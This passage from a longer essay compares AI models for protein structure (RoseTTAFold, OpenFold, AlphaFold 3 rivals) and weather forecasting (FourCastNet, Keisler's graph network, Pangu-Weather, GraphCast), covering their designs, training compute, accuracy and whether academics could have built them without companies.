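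The hardware limit was mainly memory. The group couldn't train on large proteins whole, so it gave the network pairs of segments totalling 260 residues and averaged the predictions from many pairs. This was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once. Because RoseTTAFold had been trained on separate segments of one protein, it could also accept segments from two proteins and predict how they fit together, which AlphaFold 2 had not been shown to do at CASP14. In tests on complexes of two or three chains, many predictions had TM-scores above 0.8, although the network had trained only on single chains.

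DeepMind released its own version for complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer, in October 2021. By then Minkyung Baek, first author on the RoseTTAFold paper, had found that AlphaFold 2 could also model complexes if users left a large gap in the residue numbering between chains. AlphaFold-Multimer was more accurate than this workaround, but outside researchers had been quick to find new uses for AlphaFold 2.

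RoseTTAFold was also useful to experimenters. Crystallographers often need a good approximate model to work out a structure from X-ray data. Baek and colleagues tried RoseTTAFold's predictions on four datasets that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and solved all four. Predictions from trRosetta hadn't been accurate enough for any of them.

### OpenFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's trained parameters and the code to run the model, but withheld the training code and the full set of alignments. Biologists could use the model to predict structures, but they couldn't readily retrain it for another task, the way DeepMind did to make AlphaFold-Multimer.

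Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts and trained the model from scratch, as they describe in *OpenFold* (2024). The lead authors worked at Columbia and Harvard, and AlQuraishi was the senior author. The team released its code and trained parameters in June 2022, eleven months after DeepMind's paper, and posted a preprint that November. They copied the design so exactly that OpenFold and AlphaFold can run with each other's parameters.

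The accuracy matched too. The companion paper *OpenProteinSet* (2023) reports the results on 90 protein domains from CASP15, the 2022 contest. OpenFold's mean GDT_TS was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half the domains. (These scores are lower than AlphaFold 2's 92.4 in 2020 partly because they are means rather than medians, and they come from different proteins.)

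Training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 NVIDIA A100s, or nearly seven weeks if all of them ran continuously. Ahdritz and colleagues thank five organisations for providing computing: the Flatiron Institute, a privately funded research centre; the Texas Advanced Computing Center; the volunteer group OpenBioML; Stability AI, a start-up known for image generation; and NVIDIA. They also used a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre. Universities led the project but depended partly on AI companies for computing.

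OpenFold also depended on AlphaFold 2 for much of its training data. DeepMind had used self-distillation, which meant first training an early version of its model and then using that version's predictions as training data. The OpenFold team didn't have the resources for that extra round, so it used AlphaFold 2's published parameters to predict about 270,000 structures, which made up most of the training examples. The full run therefore shows that outsiders could rebuild the system using the original's predictions, which is easier than rebuilding it without them.

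Ahdritz and colleagues partly addressed this concern with smaller experiments that left out the predicted structures. They trained OpenFold on random samples of the experimental structures and measured accuracy with lDDT-Cα, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the predicted distances between nearby residues match the real ones. The model peaked at 0.83 with all the data and passed 0.81 with 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the total. With only 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at CASP13, though the two models were tested on different proteins.

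The team then removed entire kinds of structure from the training data. Most proteins consist largely of coils called helices and flatter arrangements called sheets. A model trained on proteins that were mostly helices, or mostly sheets, still scored about 0.7 on proteins that combined the two. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the network learns more from local patterns than from the overall shapes of proteins.

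The main run reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the total, and 95% after 2,500. Eight A100s could complete the first 1,500 GPU-hours in about eight days. Further training still helped, since briefly trained models miss rarer local structures and are worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. The alignments also carry much structural information, so even the 1,000-chain model had far more to learn from than its 1,000 structures.

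These results suggest that academics failed to build AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind because they lacked the design, not because of the amount of data or the cost of one training run. Finding the design would have taken many experiments, and nobody knew in advance that such short runs would be informative.

OpenFold also shows how much practical work remains after a design is public. Some training runs stalled at an lDDT-Cα of 0.30 to 0.35 for thousands of steps. After the main run, the team traced this to how DeepMind's procedure capped large errors, and found a fix. The team also discovered that a bug had hidden many template structures from the model during the first and longest phase of training. It fixed the code for the later phases but lacked the resources to retrain the whole model.

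Other academic groups had even less computing power. *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures* (2023) adapted OpenFold's trained model on four A100s for about 12 days, and reported being unable to match the original number of GPUs. NVIDIA optimised OpenFold's training and reached an lDDT-Cα of 0.9 in 10 hours on 2,080 of its newer H100s. A company with that many chips could test a major change every day, while an academic group had enough computing to train the model once.

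### AlphaFold 3 and its competitors

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind published the method in May 2024 without the code, and offered a web server that limited daily use and prohibited commercial use. Many scientists objected that they couldn't properly check or build on the work. That November, DeepMind released the code for running the model. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) reports that it also made the trained parameters available for academic research. Drug companies still couldn't use the parameters commercially, so they had good reason to want an alternative.

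Baidu, the Chinese search company, had already released a competing model, HelixFold3, in August, and Chai Discovery, an American start-up, had released Chai-1 in September. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November, the same month as DeepMind's code. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, followed with Protenix. A consortium of academic laboratories and companies that had grown out of the OpenFold project took longer to release its model, OpenFold3.

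The table gives the delay from DeepMind's first detailed public presentation of each version. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conferences of December 2018 and December 2020, and AlphaFold 3 in a paper in May 2024.

| Model | DeepMind's original | Lead builders | Kind of builder | Public by | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trRosetta | AlphaFold 1 | University of Washington, Nankai University | Universities | August 2019 | 8 |
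| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2 | University of Washington | University | July 2021 | 7 |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold 2 | Columbia, Harvard | Universities | June 2022 | 18 |
| HelixFold3 | AlphaFold 3 | Baidu | Large technology company | August 2024 | 3 |
| Chai-1 | AlphaFold 3 | Chai Discovery | Start-up | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | AlphaFold 3 | MIT | University | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | AlphaFold 3 | ByteDance | Large technology company | Early 2025 | About 8 |
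| OpenFold3 (preview) | AlphaFold 3 | OpenFold Consortium | Universities and companies | October 2025 | 17 |

University groups produced the best-known counterparts to the first two versions of AlphaFold. Baidu released the first counterpart to the third, HelixFold3, but a start-up followed a month later and MIT two months after that. HelixFold3 and ByteDance's Protenix show that DeepMind had competitors among companies, but they provide little evidence of what a biology department can do, because Baidu and ByteDance are themselves large AI developers with plenty of chips and engineers.

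A release date also doesn't indicate a model's accuracy, which is harder to compare for AlphaFold 3 because another model might match it on protein complexes but do worse on drugs or RNA. Still, by August 2026 John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, thought the field no longer relied on DeepMind to advance the work. The company had just broken up its AlphaFold team, and Moult told Scientific American that he expected little effect "because other people are now doing it, too".

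According to Moult, everyone still struggles to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (January 2026), Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's network on a dataset that left out proteins' alternative shapes, then tested whether it could predict them. It predicted 57% correctly, mostly those involving small or moderate changes, and consistently failed on proteins that switch from one fold to another. Models with other designs have struggled with these proteins too. Companies continue to enter the field, and Apple recently released SimpleFold, which works without alignments of related sequences.

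### Whether copying counts

One could object that these reproductions show only that copying is easier than discovery. AlQuraishi made a similar point in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, before anyone had copied AlphaFold 2. He wrote that in a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach a solution or how long it will take. Once someone has found a solution, experts know which pieces they need, and the rest is engineering, even if it takes more labour than the discovery did. Yang and colleagues conceded as much about trRosetta when they wrote of the field's leading experts that they "had the benefit of their experience".

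OpenFold is weak evidence that academics would have matched AlphaFold on their own, because it deliberately reproduced a published design with help from the original model. RoseTTAFold is stronger evidence, since Baker's laboratory had to invent much of its own design. But DeepMind had already told the group in a talk which ideas to combine and, just as usefully, that such accuracy was possible. Without that talk, the group might have spent years on other approaches. The delays in the table therefore show how long DeepMind could keep the capability to itself, not when academics would have reached it alone.

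The delays may also understate what academics could do, because universities offer little reward for reproducing a known result. AlQuraishi complained that journals in biology and machine learning value better performance over new ideas, so a new method that only matches existing results is hard to publish. He advised academics to release their work between contests, as the trRosetta team had, so that DeepMind's publicity wouldn't overshadow it. An exact copy of AlphaFold 2 was even less novel, which may help explain why OpenFold took so much longer than RoseTTAFold.

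Academics also used the models for purposes that DeepMind hadn't pursued as far. Before CASP14, the laboratories of David Baker and Sergey Ovchinnikov, who was then at Harvard, had written three papers that used trRosetta to design new proteins. This work built on a test by Yang and colleagues, who had run trRosetta on 18 artificial proteins with no natural relatives. Given only a single sequence for each protein, it predicted the shapes of the artificial proteins more accurately than those of natural ones. According to AlQuraishi, Hassabis still described protein design as one of DeepMind's goals at that point.

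## FourCastNet and the first learned weather models

Researchers at public institutions were trying to forecast the weather with neural networks well before the companies were. In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) described a small network they had trained at ECMWF. University groups then improved on the idea. NVIDIA's FourCastNet came out in February 2022. In the same month, Keisler (2022) presented a model he had built alone and trained for about $370, in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*. Both models came close to the accuracy of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for several days ahead.

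### How physics-based forecasts work

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, radar and satellites supply millions of measurements a day, but these don't cover the whole atmosphere. *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021) explains how forecasters fill the gaps using data assimilation. They adjust an earlier forecast to fit the new measurements, allowing for errors in both. This gives them a complete estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, on a 3D grid.

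A supercomputer then solves equations for the motion, mass and energy of the air in each grid cell, moving forward in short time steps. Scientists represent clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a cell with approximate formulas, which they have to tune. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson tried the method with a slide rule and took six weeks to compute six hours of weather for a single place.

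Computers made the method practical, but it still requires a lot of computation. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) reported in *WeatherBench* that ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) needed about an hour on 11,664 processor cores for one ten-day forecast. Forecasters also want an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, because the spread among them shows how uncertain the outlook is. Doubling the resolution increases the computation nearly twelvefold, according to the FourCastNet paper by Pathak and colleagues.

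A learned model replaces the equations with a network trained on past weather. Most of the computing goes into training, and each forecast afterwards takes seconds.

### ERA5, the shared training data

ECMWF produced ERA5 by running the same data assimilation system over decades of observations. For each 12-hour window, the system estimates the state of the atmosphere that best fits all the measurements. ERA5 has a snapshot for every hour since 1979, and ECMWF later extended the record back to 1950. Its grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, or about 30 km at the equator, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere.

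Because ECMWF gave ERA5 away, outsiders with no weather stations, no supercomputer and no training in data assimilation could download a record of the atmosphere that experts had already cleaned and completed. Raw observations are patchy, and the instruments change over the years. ERA5 has a value for every grid point at every hour, which is why Dueben and Bauer chose it. In slides for an ECMWF workshop, Keisler called ERA5 "an incredible, under-appreciated scientific achievement". Pathak and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have built FourCastNet without it.

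The learned models also depend on physicists' work through ERA5, because ECMWF's physical model fills in whatever the instruments missed. A network trained on ERA5 can replace only the forecasting step. As Dueben and Bauer pointed out, somebody still has to run conventional data assimilation to determine the current weather. The models of 2022 therefore relied on public weather centres for their training data, and would also have needed them for the starting point of each day's forecast.

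### The academic start

Dueben and Bauer worked with one main variable, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. This height averages around 5.5 km, and a map of it shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather. They reduced ERA5 to a grid of 60 by 31 points, about 670 km apart at the equator, and trained networks on 67,200 hourly snapshots to predict the change over the next hour. They repeated the prediction to make longer forecasts.

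Dueben and Bauer's best design predicted each point from a small square of neighbours. This caused trouble at the poles, where the lines of longitude meet, and some versions developed chequerboard patterns there that ruined the forecast. According to Rasp and colleagues, the best network still performed worse than a physical model on a similarly coarse grid. But Dueben and Bauer thought that physics-based global models "may become obsolete", and that a fair test would require training on the scale of a large supercomputing project. So ECMWF had staff who took the idea seriously in 2018, but they expected it to need much more computing than it did.

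Jonathan Weyn and Dale Durran of the University of Washington, with Rich Caruana, followed with a 2019 network that covered only the Northern Hemisphere and predicted two quantities. Its forecasts were more accurate than long-term averages up to five days ahead. Their 2020 model covered the whole globe, with four variables on a grid of about 1.9 degrees. It projected the globe onto the faces of a cube to reduce distortion near the poles. *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, 2021) describes a version with six variables and a grid of about 1.4 degrees.

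These groups had used different data and different scores, so nobody could say whose model was best. In February 2020, Rasp and colleagues published WeatherBench to fix that. The team came from the Technical University of Munich, ECMWF, and the universities of Stockholm, Washington and Toronto, and it included both Dueben and Weyn. They shrank ERA5 to files that a university group could handle, with the coarsest version taking up 191 GB, and set a common test: predict the weather of 2017 and 2018 three and five days ahead. The main score is the root mean squared error,

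RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ L(φ) (forecast − ERA5)² ]

averaged over all the forecasts. The sum runs over the N grid points, and the weight L(φ) is proportional to the cosine of the latitude φ. Without it, the polar regions would count for too much, because grid points crowd together there.

WeatherBench gave weather researchers a public benchmark that newcomers could attempt, as CASP had done for protein researchers, though WeatherBench entrants could see the answers. Rasp and colleagues also supplied baseline scores. The table shows some of them for the height of the 500 hPa surface, converted to metres.

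| Forecast | Error at 3 days (m) | Error at 5 days (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for that week of the year | 83 | 83 |
| Simple neural network | 64 | 77 |
| IFS on a 310 km grid | 50 | 76 |
| IFS on a 210 km grid | 27 | 47 |
| IFS, operational version | 16 | 34 |

The simple network predicted three or five days ahead in a single step. When Rasp and colleagues trained the same design to take six-hour steps and chained them together, its errors grew so quickly that by day three its forecasts were less accurate than the weekly average.

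They saw two larger obstacles. Forty years of hourly data contain about 350,000 snapshots, but consecutive hours look much alike. If weather patterns change about once a day, there are only about 15,000 independent examples, perhaps too few for a large network. They also expected a competitive model to need a fine grid, which would not fit in a single GPU's memory.

### What experts expected in 2021

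Schultz and colleagues worked at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and published their review a year before FourCastNet. They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical weather models would one day become obsolete, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". Many other meteorologists were more doubtful, objecting that nobody could explain how a deep network reached its answer and that nothing forced it to obey the laws of physics. Schultz and colleagues thought part of this scepticism was unfair, because some researchers had tried networks far too simple for the atmosphere and then used the poor results to dismiss neural networks altogether.

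In their review, Schultz and colleagues asked whether a single network could replace the whole chain from raw observations to finished forecast, a harder task than the one FourCastNet took on. FourCastNet and Keisler's model both started from ERA5, with the assimilation already done. The two models' results show that the experts underestimated how soon a network could do the middle step, but leave open whether one could replace the whole chain.

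### How FourCastNet works

FourCastNet's main advance was its grid, which matched ERA5's full resolution. Earlier networks couldn't represent a hurricane properly, because a storm might cover only a few of their grid points. Pathak and colleagues built the model as follows:

1. The input is a snapshot of 20 variables on a grid of 720 by 1,440 points. They include temperature, pressure and wind near the surface, and wind, temperature and humidity at a few heights.
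2. The model cuts the grid into 16,200 patches of 8 by 8 points and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers.
3. A Fourier transform rewrites these lists as a sum of waves, some spanning the globe and others only a few patches long.
4. A small network adjusts the waves, and the model then sets the weakest components to zero. An inverse transform turns the waves back into patches, and the model adds the result to the patches it started with.
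5. Another small network processes each patch separately.
6. After 12 layers of this, the model converts the patches into a map of the weather six hours later. That map becomes the next input, and 28 such steps make a week's forecast.

In symbols, the mixing of information between patches is

Z = DFT(X),  Z′ = S(MLP(Z)),  Y = IDFT(Z′) + X

Here X holds the patches, DFT and IDFT are the Fourier transform and its inverse, and MLP is the small network. The function S(x) = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ, 0), with λ = 0.01, sets values within 0.01 of zero to zero and moves all others 0.01 closer to it.

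Using waves greatly reduces the computation needed. An ordinary vision transformer uses attention, which on this grid would have to compare about 262 million pairs of patches in each layer. A wave extends across the whole map, so changing one wave alters every patch. The computation grows only slightly faster than the number of patches, instead of with its square. Pathak and colleagues estimated that the best WeatherBench network of the time would need 83 GB of memory to handle a single example on their grid, while FourCastNet needed about 10 GB. Three of the FourCastNet researchers, all with university affiliations, had earlier helped develop the Fourier approach for simulating turbulent fluids.

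The team trained the model in two stages to keep errors from building up. The model first learned to predict one step ahead, using 54,020 snapshots from 1979 to 2015. It then predicted two steps, using its first prediction as the input for the second, and the training penalised errors in both. A separate network estimates rainfall from the main model's output, because rain is zero in most places and hard to learn alongside smoother quantities.

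### FourCastNet's skill and cost

FourCastNet was about as accurate as the IFS for up to three days when tested on weather from 2018, and slightly less accurate for the rest of the week. It did better on some measures of rain, wind and temperature in the first two days. It could produce a week's forecast in under two seconds. Pathak and colleagues estimated that it was about 45,000 times faster than the IFS on the same number of computers, though they compared GPUs with CPUs, and the IFS predicts far more variables.

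The comparison favored FourCastNet in some respects. Its forecasts started from ERA5, also the reference for scoring, whereas the IFS forecasts started from ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. This helps a learned model most in the first days, when FourCastNet looked strongest. The IFS forecasts also came from a version with an 18 km grid, although ECMWF was by then running a 9 km version. Pathak and colleagues acknowledged that the IFS was generally more accurate. FourCastNet underestimated the heaviest rainfall about twice as badly as the IFS did, and it missed part of the sudden fall in pressure as Hurricane Michael intensified in 2018.

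Training FourCastNet took about 16 hours on 64 NVIDIA A100s, or roughly 43 GPU-days. Aurora's initial training later took about 13 times as many GPU-days on the same kind of chip. At the price Keisler paid to rent an A100, FourCastNet's final training run would have cost about $2,900. A university department could have afforded that, although the figure excludes failed experiments.

FourCastNet also relied on people and machines from outside NVIDIA. Six of its 13 authors worked elsewhere, two at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and four at Michigan, Rice and Purdue. Two of the seven NVIDIA authors also had posts at Caltech. The team used NVIDIA's Selene cluster and Perlmutter, a public machine at Berkeley, and had computing support from Jülich, where Schultz and colleagues had written their cautious review. They also thanked Dueben for his comments. The project took less than a year.

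### Ryan Keisler's model

Keisler's paper listed a personal email address and no institution. He had been a cosmologist at Chicago and Stanford before moving into industry, where he was chief scientist at Descartes Labs, a company that analyses satellite images. On his website, he says he "independently conceived and executed" the weather project in 2021. He told the ECMWF workshop that he was partly curious and liked the idea of running a good global forecast for less than a dollar.

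His model uses a coarser grid than FourCastNet, with points one degree apart, but it covers more of the atmosphere's depth. It tracks six variables at 13 levels, about five million numbers in all, against about 21 million for FourCastNet. It is a graph neural network, which treats places as nodes in a network and passes information along the links between them:

1. An encoder gathers the data from the latitude-longitude grid onto 5,882 nodes spread almost evenly over the globe, about 330 km apart. Even spacing avoids the crowding at the poles that had troubled Dueben and Bauer.
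2. In each of nine rounds, every node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its own state. Small learned networks compute both the messages and the updates.
3. A decoder returns to the original grid and predicts the change over the next six hours.

Keisler trained the model on chains of 4, then 8, then 12 steps, so it learned to handle its own errors over forecasts of up to three days. The final run took 5.5 days on one A100. He found no sign of overfitting, meaning the model did as well on years outside its training data as on years within it. This settled the worry about overfitting behind WeatherBench, at least for a network of this size.

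Keisler's model was generally more accurate outside the tropics in 2020 than the US weather service's Global Forecast System and generally less accurate than ECMWF's model. He cautioned that he had scored all the forecasts at a coarse scale, where ECMWF's fine detail counts for little, and that his own started from ERA5, whose 12-hour windows can include observations made after the forecast's official start. He shifted his results by six hours to allow for this. He also noted that his forecasts grew too smooth over time and developed hexagonal patterns after about six days.

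Even with those reservations, his result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first competitive weather models required a large company. One person with a rented GPU got close to a forecasting system ECMWF had developed over decades. The model also had a lasting influence. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), an updated benchmark, includes it for comparison, and *Decomposing weather forecasting into advection and convection with neural networks* (2024) describes DeepMind's GraphCast as its "superior follow-up".

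Keisler did depend on what AI companies had made available. His design draws heavily on a 2021 paper about simulating physical systems with graph networks, three of whose four authors later worked on GraphCast. He wrote the model with free software from Google and DeepMind. He also credited the A100's 40 GB of memory. The chip that Weyn's group had used had 16 or 32 GB, and the one used for the best WeatherBench entry had 11 GB. Their smaller memory helps explain why the academic models of 2020 stayed so coarse. A public institute could have rented the same chip as Keisler and downloaded the same software, so these tools gave the companies no advantage.

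The $370 covers only the last training run. Keisler reached his design through many small experiments and had no clean tests to show which choices mattered most. He thought the important ones included representing the atmosphere more densely than earlier models did and the way he scaled the errors during training. His one-degree grid also has only a sixteenth as many points as FourCastNet's, and he didn't try to predict rain or surface wind, which many users care about most. A team was more useful for higher resolution and these forecasts, but FourCastNet's team was half academic and needed only 43 GPU-days to train its final model.

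### What NVIDIA gains, and Earth-2 in 2026

Pathak and colleagues justified their work by its public benefits, such as earlier disaster warnings and better planning for wind farms. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest. The IFS ran on ordinary processors (Intel's, in the comparison above), while learned models run on GPUs. Any weather service, energy company or insurer that adopts these models becomes a possible customer for NVIDIA's chips, so NVIDIA can profit from a model it gives away.

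Direct sales to forecasters are unlikely to be the main attraction for NVIDIA, however. A learned forecast needs so little computing that Pathak and colleagues imagined running one on a desktop with a single GPU. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Open Road In AI Weather Forecasting* cites an estimate that the market for AI weather forecasting could reach $926 million a year by 2033, which is small for a company of NVIDIA's size. FourCastNet was probably worth more as a demonstration that GPUs could take over work from conventional supercomputers. Larger ensembles and finer grids would also use more chips than a single forecast does.

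NVIDIA now offers its weather models through Earth-2, a platform that it launched in 2024. Besides FourCastNet, the platform includes CorrDiff, which adds local detail to coarse forecasts, and a toolkit that also runs models from ECMWF and Microsoft. In January 2026 the company added three open models:

- Earth-2 Medium Range forecasts more than 70 variables up to 15 days ahead. NVIDIA says it outperforms GenCast, an open model from Google.
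- Earth-2 Nowcasting predicts local storms up to six hours ahead at a resolution of about a kilometre. NVIDIA trained it directly on satellite observations, so countries without long local records could use it too.
- Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation estimates the current state of the atmosphere in minutes on GPUs, where a supercomputer takes hours.

Israel's weather service already uses CorrDiff, and S&P Global Energy uses it to assess risk. The Weather Company is evaluating the storm model. Mike Pritchard, NVIDIA's director of climate simulation research and a professor at the University of California, Irvine, told reporters that some countries want control over their own forecasts. He also said the medium-range model moves away from "hand-tailored niche AI architectures" towards the simple transformers that work in other fields. NVIDIA's newest weather model is therefore closer in design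 to general AI than FourCastNet was.

The assimilation model handles the step that FourCastNet and Keisler left to the public centres. Pritchard said this step takes up about half of the supercomputing in traditional forecasting and that AI had barely been applied to it. If the model proves reliable in daily use, a weather service could produce a forecast from observations without running a physics-based model, which is close to the full replacement that Schultz and colleagues considered in 2021.

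## Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora: three company weather models

In early 2022, FourCastNet and Keisler's model came close to the accuracy of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. By the end of that year, Huawei and DeepMind claimed that their models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, had beaten those forecasts. Microsoft's Aurora followed in 2024.

Such claims depend on which ECMWF forecast a model competes with. HRES is ECMWF's best single forecast, with grid points about 9 km apart, and ENS is its ensemble. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both competed with single forecasts, and DeepMind took another year to produce a model that challenged ENS.

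| | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6, all at Huawei Cloud | 18, all at Google | 18, of whom 15 held posts at Microsoft |
| Parameters | 256 million, in four networks | 36.7 million | 1.3 billion |
| Training | 192 V100 GPUs, about 16 days per network | 32 TPU v4s, about four weeks | 32 A100 GPUs, two and a half weeks, then fine-tuning |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° | 0.25° or 0.1° |
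| Weather quantities at each point | 69 | 227 | 69 |
| Rain | Not predicted | Predicted but not scored | Not predicted |

### Pangu-Weather's three-dimensional transformer

The Huawei team approached weather forecasting as an image recognition problem. In their preprint, Bi and colleagues call computer vision the field most similar to weather forecasting and describe the numbers on a weather map as pixels. They criticized earlier networks, including FourCastNet, for handling the atmosphere as flat maps and for needing too many steps to forecast several days ahead.

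FourCastNet put all its variables for one place into a single list, so nothing in its design indicated that the air at one pressure level lies directly above the air at another. Pangu-Weather makes height a third dimension of the grid:

1. The input has five quantities at each of 13 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, two components of the wind, and the height of the pressure surface. Four more describe conditions near the ground.
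2. The model cuts the upper air into blocks two levels deep and four grid points on each side, and the surface into flat patches of the same width. It turns each block or patch into a list of numbers. The result is a box of 8 by 360 by 181 entries.
3. Each entry exchanges information with others through attention, but only inside a window of at most 144 entries. The next layer shifts the windows by half their width, so information can cross the old borders.
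4. After two layers, the model merges neighbouring entries to halve the horizontal resolution. It works at that scale for 12 layers, then restores the resolution for the last two.
5. A final step converts the entries back into weather maps.

Windows make the calculation practical. With them, each full-resolution layer compares about 75 million pairs of entries, instead of the about 272 billion it would have to compare if every entry in the box attended to every other.

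The windows come from the Swin transformer, a design for recognising images, and the Huawei team changed one part of it to suit the Earth. Attention within a window follows the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = SoftMax(QKᵀ / √D + B) V

The network computes three lists from each entry, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V contain these lists for all the entries, and D is the length of each list. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant each entry is to every other, and B adjusts the scores according to position. SoftMax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.

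In the Swin transformer, B depends only on the relative position of two entries. That works for photographs, since a cat looks much the same in any corner. On a weather map, absolute position also matters, because grid points are closer together near the poles, and wind and temperature vary with latitude and height. Bi and colleagues gave each band of latitude and height its own values of B, shared across all longitudes. This multiplied the number of values by 527 in the first layer without adding computation, and the network learned faster.

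### Fewer steps to the same forecast

To keep errors from building up over repeated steps, Pangu-Weather uses four separate networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. For any target, the program uses the longest step that still fits. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the journal version of the work, give the example of a forecast for 56 hours ahead:

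56 = 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1

Combining Pangu-Weather's networks produces a 56-hour forecast in five steps, whereas the one-hour network alone would take 56. A week-ahead forecast takes seven steps with the 24-hour network and 28 with a six-hour network like FourCastNet. The Huawei team tested each network alone on weather from March 2018 and found that errors grew much more slowly with 24-hour steps.

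Under this scheme, a 72-hour forecast takes three steps but a 71-hour forecast takes eight, so the forecast for the earlier hour is noticeably less accurate. Forecasts for successive hours also come from different combinations of networks and may not fit together smoothly.

Training four networks separately also saved memory. FourCastNet's developers had trained it on two chained predictions, which roughly doubles the memory needed. Bi and colleagues trained each network on a single step and used the memory they saved for a larger model. Even so, each of their 192 GPUs could hold only one training example at a time, and the networks were still improving when the computing budget ran out. A month later, DeepMind reported a more accurate model that had used about a thirteenth as many chip-days. DeepMind's chips were faster, but not nearly thirteen times faster, so Huawei's larger training run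 did not give it a lasting lead.

### Pangu-Weather's results and their limits

Pangu-Weather's error in forecasting the height of the 500 hPa surface five days ahead was about 30 metres, compared with 34 for ECMWF's single forecast and 47 for FourCastNet. Across variables, its errors were typically about 10% below ECMWF's. Its five-day forecast was about as accurate as ECMWF's four-and-a-half-day forecast.

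The team also followed the paths of 88 tropical cyclones from 2018. Three days ahead, Pangu-Weather misplaced the centre of a storm by 120 km on average, and HRES by 162 km. Five days ahead, the average errors were 196 km for Pangu-Weather and 272 km for HRES. Pangu-Weather predicted that Typhoon Yutu would head for the Philippines two days before HRES did.

In the preprint, Bi and colleagues wrote that these results "end the debate" over whether AI could outdo conventional forecasting. In the journal version, they limited the claim to tests on reanalysis data. The team called the cyclone comparison "somewhat unfair" because Pangu-Weather, like FourCastNet, had started from ERA5, whereas ECMWF's forecasts had not.

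Pangu-Weather was much worse at predicting how strong a cyclone would be. The lower the pressure at the centre of a storm, the stronger its winds, and Pangu-Weather's central pressure was often 50 hPa too high, enough to make a violent typhoon look like a modest storm. Bi and colleagues blamed ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to capture the core of a cyclone. Its storms are therefore too weak, and a network trained on them will predict weak storms too. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because for several quantities Pangu-Weather underestimated extremes more the further ahead it forecast, while the bias in ECMWF's forecasts stayed about the same.

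### GraphCast's mesh

DeepMind's GraphCast receives and returns weather data on the usual grid of 721 by 1,440 points, but processes it on a mesh whose points are spread almost evenly over the globe. Each grid point has 227 quantities, so a single state of the atmosphere contains about 236 million numbers, more than three times as many as in Pangu-Weather.

To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. They split each triangle into four and pushed the new corners out to the surface of the sphere. After six rounds they had 40,962 points, called nodes, roughly 120 km apart. They also kept the links from every earlier round. The shortest links join neighbouring nodes, while the 30 longest are the edges of the original icosahedron and each span about 7,000 km.

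The long links matter because information moves along one link at a time. GraphCast passes messages 16 times for each six-hour prediction. With only the shortest links, information about a pressure change could travel less than 2,000 km in those 16 rounds, but the long links can carry it across the planet. Otherwise GraphCast makes a prediction in the same three stages as Keisler's model: an encoder, rounds of message passing and a decoder. The decoder returns the information to the grid, where each point draws on the three nodes at the corners of the triangle that contains it.

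In symbols, one round of message passing is

e′ = MLP(e, vₛ, vᵣ),  v′ = MLP(v, Σ e′)

Here e is the list of numbers attached to a link, vₛ and vᵣ are the lists for the nodes that send and receive along it, and v is the list for the node being updated. The sum covers all the links that arrive at that node. Each MLP is a small neural network, and links and nodes use different ones. The model then adds the new values to the old ones. Each of the 16 rounds has its own parameters.

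### From learned simulators to weather

Very little of this design came from weather research. DeepMind researchers had been training graph networks for years to imitate physical processes. A 2018 paper by Peter Battaglia and many colleagues described the sequence of encoder, message passing and decoder as a general method. A 2020 paper applied it to simulations of materials such as fluids, and a 2021 paper extended it to the meshes that engineers use to calculate how solids bend and air flows. Battaglia and Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez worked on all three papers and then on GraphCast. Their careers, like those of the staff who moved from AlphaFold to GraphCast, support the talent explanation.

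Keisler, working alone outside DeepMind with a rented GPU, applied the simulator work to weather before DeepMind did. His model built on the 2021 paper, came out ten months before GraphCast, and removed much of the doubt about whether DeepMind's ideas would work for weather. Lam and colleagues cite his "promising results" and thank him for advice. DeepMind added the long links, a grid with 16 times as many points, nearly three times as many pressure levels, and a much longer training run.

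Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise the average of

Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (forecastᵢⱼ − ERA5ᵢⱼ)²

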